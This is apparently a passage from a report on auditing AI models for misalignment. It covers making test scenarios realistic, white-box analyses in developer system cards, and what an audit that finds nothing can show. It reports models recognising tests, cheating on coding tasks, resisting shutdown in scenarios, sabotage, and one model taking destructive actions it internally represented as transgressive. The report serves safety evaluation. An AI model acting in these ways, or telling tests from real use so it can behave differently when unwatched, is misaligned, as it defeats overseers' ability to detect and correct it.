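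The auditor can still send messages and roll back or restart the conversation. It still invents most tool results. When the target runs a command, for example, Dish intercepts the call and the auditor writes the output. The auditor can also rewrite details that the agent's software adds to the conversation, such as a working directory that would contradict the scenario.

Notes that the agent saves through an intercepted tool are therefore as fictitious as those in a standard audit. But planning tools, such as to-do lists, run inside the agent's software, so an auditor should check that rollback also restores these lists before relying on it.

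#### How much realism improves

Ahlqvist and colleagues tested Dish on 12 coding scenarios and 12 reworded versions of them. They gave a copy of the target one transcript from an audit and one from real use, and asked it which was more realistic. The realism win rate is the share of comparisons in which the copy chose the audit transcript. It would be about 50% if the two kinds of transcript were indistinguishable.

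| Target | Standard Petri | With Dish |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1% | 3% |

Only the gains for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are statistically significant. The targets also voiced suspicion about as often with Dish as without it. Four of the five models still chose the real transcript at least 97% of the time, so many other clues remain even with real prompts and tool definitions.

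Another approach leaves the auditor in control but gives it real material to copy. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, supplied system prompts, tool definitions and codebases from actual products. In scenarios that tempted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to cheat on a coding task, the realism win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, and the rate of cheating did not change significantly. This is mildly reassuring about earlier audits of cheating, but a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain that nobody is testing it.

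The same material barely helped in a scenario where the target could prevent its own shutdown, because the situation looked like a test. Real conversations can look like tests too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated real chats with harmful requests as less realistic than real coding sessions. Auditors should therefore compare an alarming scenario with equally alarming real conversations, or the win rate will understate the scenario's realism.

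#### Using the target as a critic

Ahlqvist and colleagues also had a copy of the target criticise each of the auditor's messages and choose the most realistic version. Across 149 briefs, this raised Sonnet 4.6's realism win rate from 10% to 26%. They then used a similar amount of compute for longer audits with many branches. The worst branches contained more concerning behaviour but were less realistic, so the better use of compute depends on whether the auditor expects the target to behave differently when it suspects a test.

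This method depends on the target being a useful critic. Only 9% of GPT-5.5's criticisms took the audit's purpose into account, compared with 49% of Opus 4.8's, and the audits that used GPT-5.5's feedback drifted from their briefs. In a small test, the drift largely disappeared when Opus 4.8 gave the feedback instead. If a diffusion model were weak at critique, its auditor could also use another model as the critic, although that model might notice different signs of a test.

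### White-box audits in system cards

A system card is the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and safety tests. Several of Anthropic's 2026 system cards report analyses of the model's internals as well as its behaviour.

Anthropic's (2026) card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, covers sabotage and evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that it is being tested. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes an experiment from Anthropic's assessment in which researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested. In automated audits, the model then cooperated somewhat more with misuse and harmful system prompts. Ordinary audits may therefore have underestimated these behaviours. But the model may recognise misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test, in which case the intervention weakened a safeguard that would also work in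 real use.

Anthropic's April card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on white-box analyses that covers large-scale monitoring of activations on transcripts from training. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods, describes an SAE about two thirds of the way through the model, with features for concepts such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". *Section 4a*, another summary, reports that representations of rule-breaking and concealment were active during some forbidden actions even when the model's written reasoning contained no sign of them, evidence that a judge reading only the transcript would have missed.

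*Claude Fable 5*, the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, also combines behavioural tests with interpretability. Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and analyses of its internals indicated that it represented these actions as transgressive while taking them.

In all of these cases, the developer examined its own model. Before Anthropic made Mythos Preview available in agentic tools inside the company, a team that included interpretability researchers had 24 hours to test it. Outside auditors who use the public interface cannot repeat the white-box analyses because they don't have the weights.

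Outside auditors may also lack some tools for controlling generation. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports a minor regression in the model's susceptibility to prefilled replies. The public interface stopped accepting prefills with Claude 4.6, so Anthropic can evidently still run a test that its customers cannot. Limited access can therefore restrict an auditor's choice of tools even when the architecture would allow all of them.

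### When an audit finds nothing

*Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* describes 160 audits of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview for code sabotage. The audits found no egregious scheming, and the model considered sabotage unprompted only once. If the audits were independent and would have caught every case, the 95% upper limit on the true rate of egregious scheming is about 1.9%. If they would have caught only half the cases, the limit rises to about 3.7%.

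Both limits apply only to scenarios like those in the audits, and only if the model behaves the same way when it detects signs of a test. More audits of the same kind would not check that second condition. A model could pass all 160 audits and still misbehave in response to an unusual request or a long history of notes.

Adding more evaluators may not help. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* warns that when most evaluators come from the target's own model family, they may agree because they share assumptions.

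Tests with a known answer give some idea of how much audits miss. In Anthropic's saboteur test, the automated auditor identified only one of three saboteurs by itself. Developers could include a model with a planted behaviour in each routine audit and publish the result alongside the deployed model's. That would show whether the audit could detect at least one real problem, although a behaviour that arose naturally might be harder to find.

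### Applying these audits to diffusion and hybrid models

None of the targets named in these audits is a diffusion model or a hybrid, as far as their developers have disclosed. The audits show that Petri works across companies and interfaces, but not whether its results are equally reliable across architectures.

An outside auditor could run a standard Petri audit on a hosted diffusion model, such as Inception's Mercury or Google's Gemini Diffusion, if the interface accepted conversations and tool calls. But the auditor could not save the model's discarded drafts or hold words fixed in the middle of a reply unless the provider exposed the generation process.

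Open-weight hybrids such as Qwen3.5 and NVIDIA's Nemotron models give auditors more control, because whoever hosts the model can correct the format of its tool calls, prefill its replies and read its activations. A useful first audit would run the same briefs on a hybrid and a transformer of similar ability, using the same hosting software. The auditor should count malformed tool calls on harmless tasks beforehand, to avoid mistaking a difference in formatting for one in alignment.

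Connecting a new coding agent to Dish takes more work. According to Meridian Labs' *Agent Scaffolds*, the auditor needs software to operate the agent, a pattern that detects the context the agent adds to conversations, and a description of the agent's tools and quirks. None of these depends on the model's layers. For a self-hosted diffusion model such as LLaDA, an auditor could also add draft logging to Petri 3.0's separate target component.
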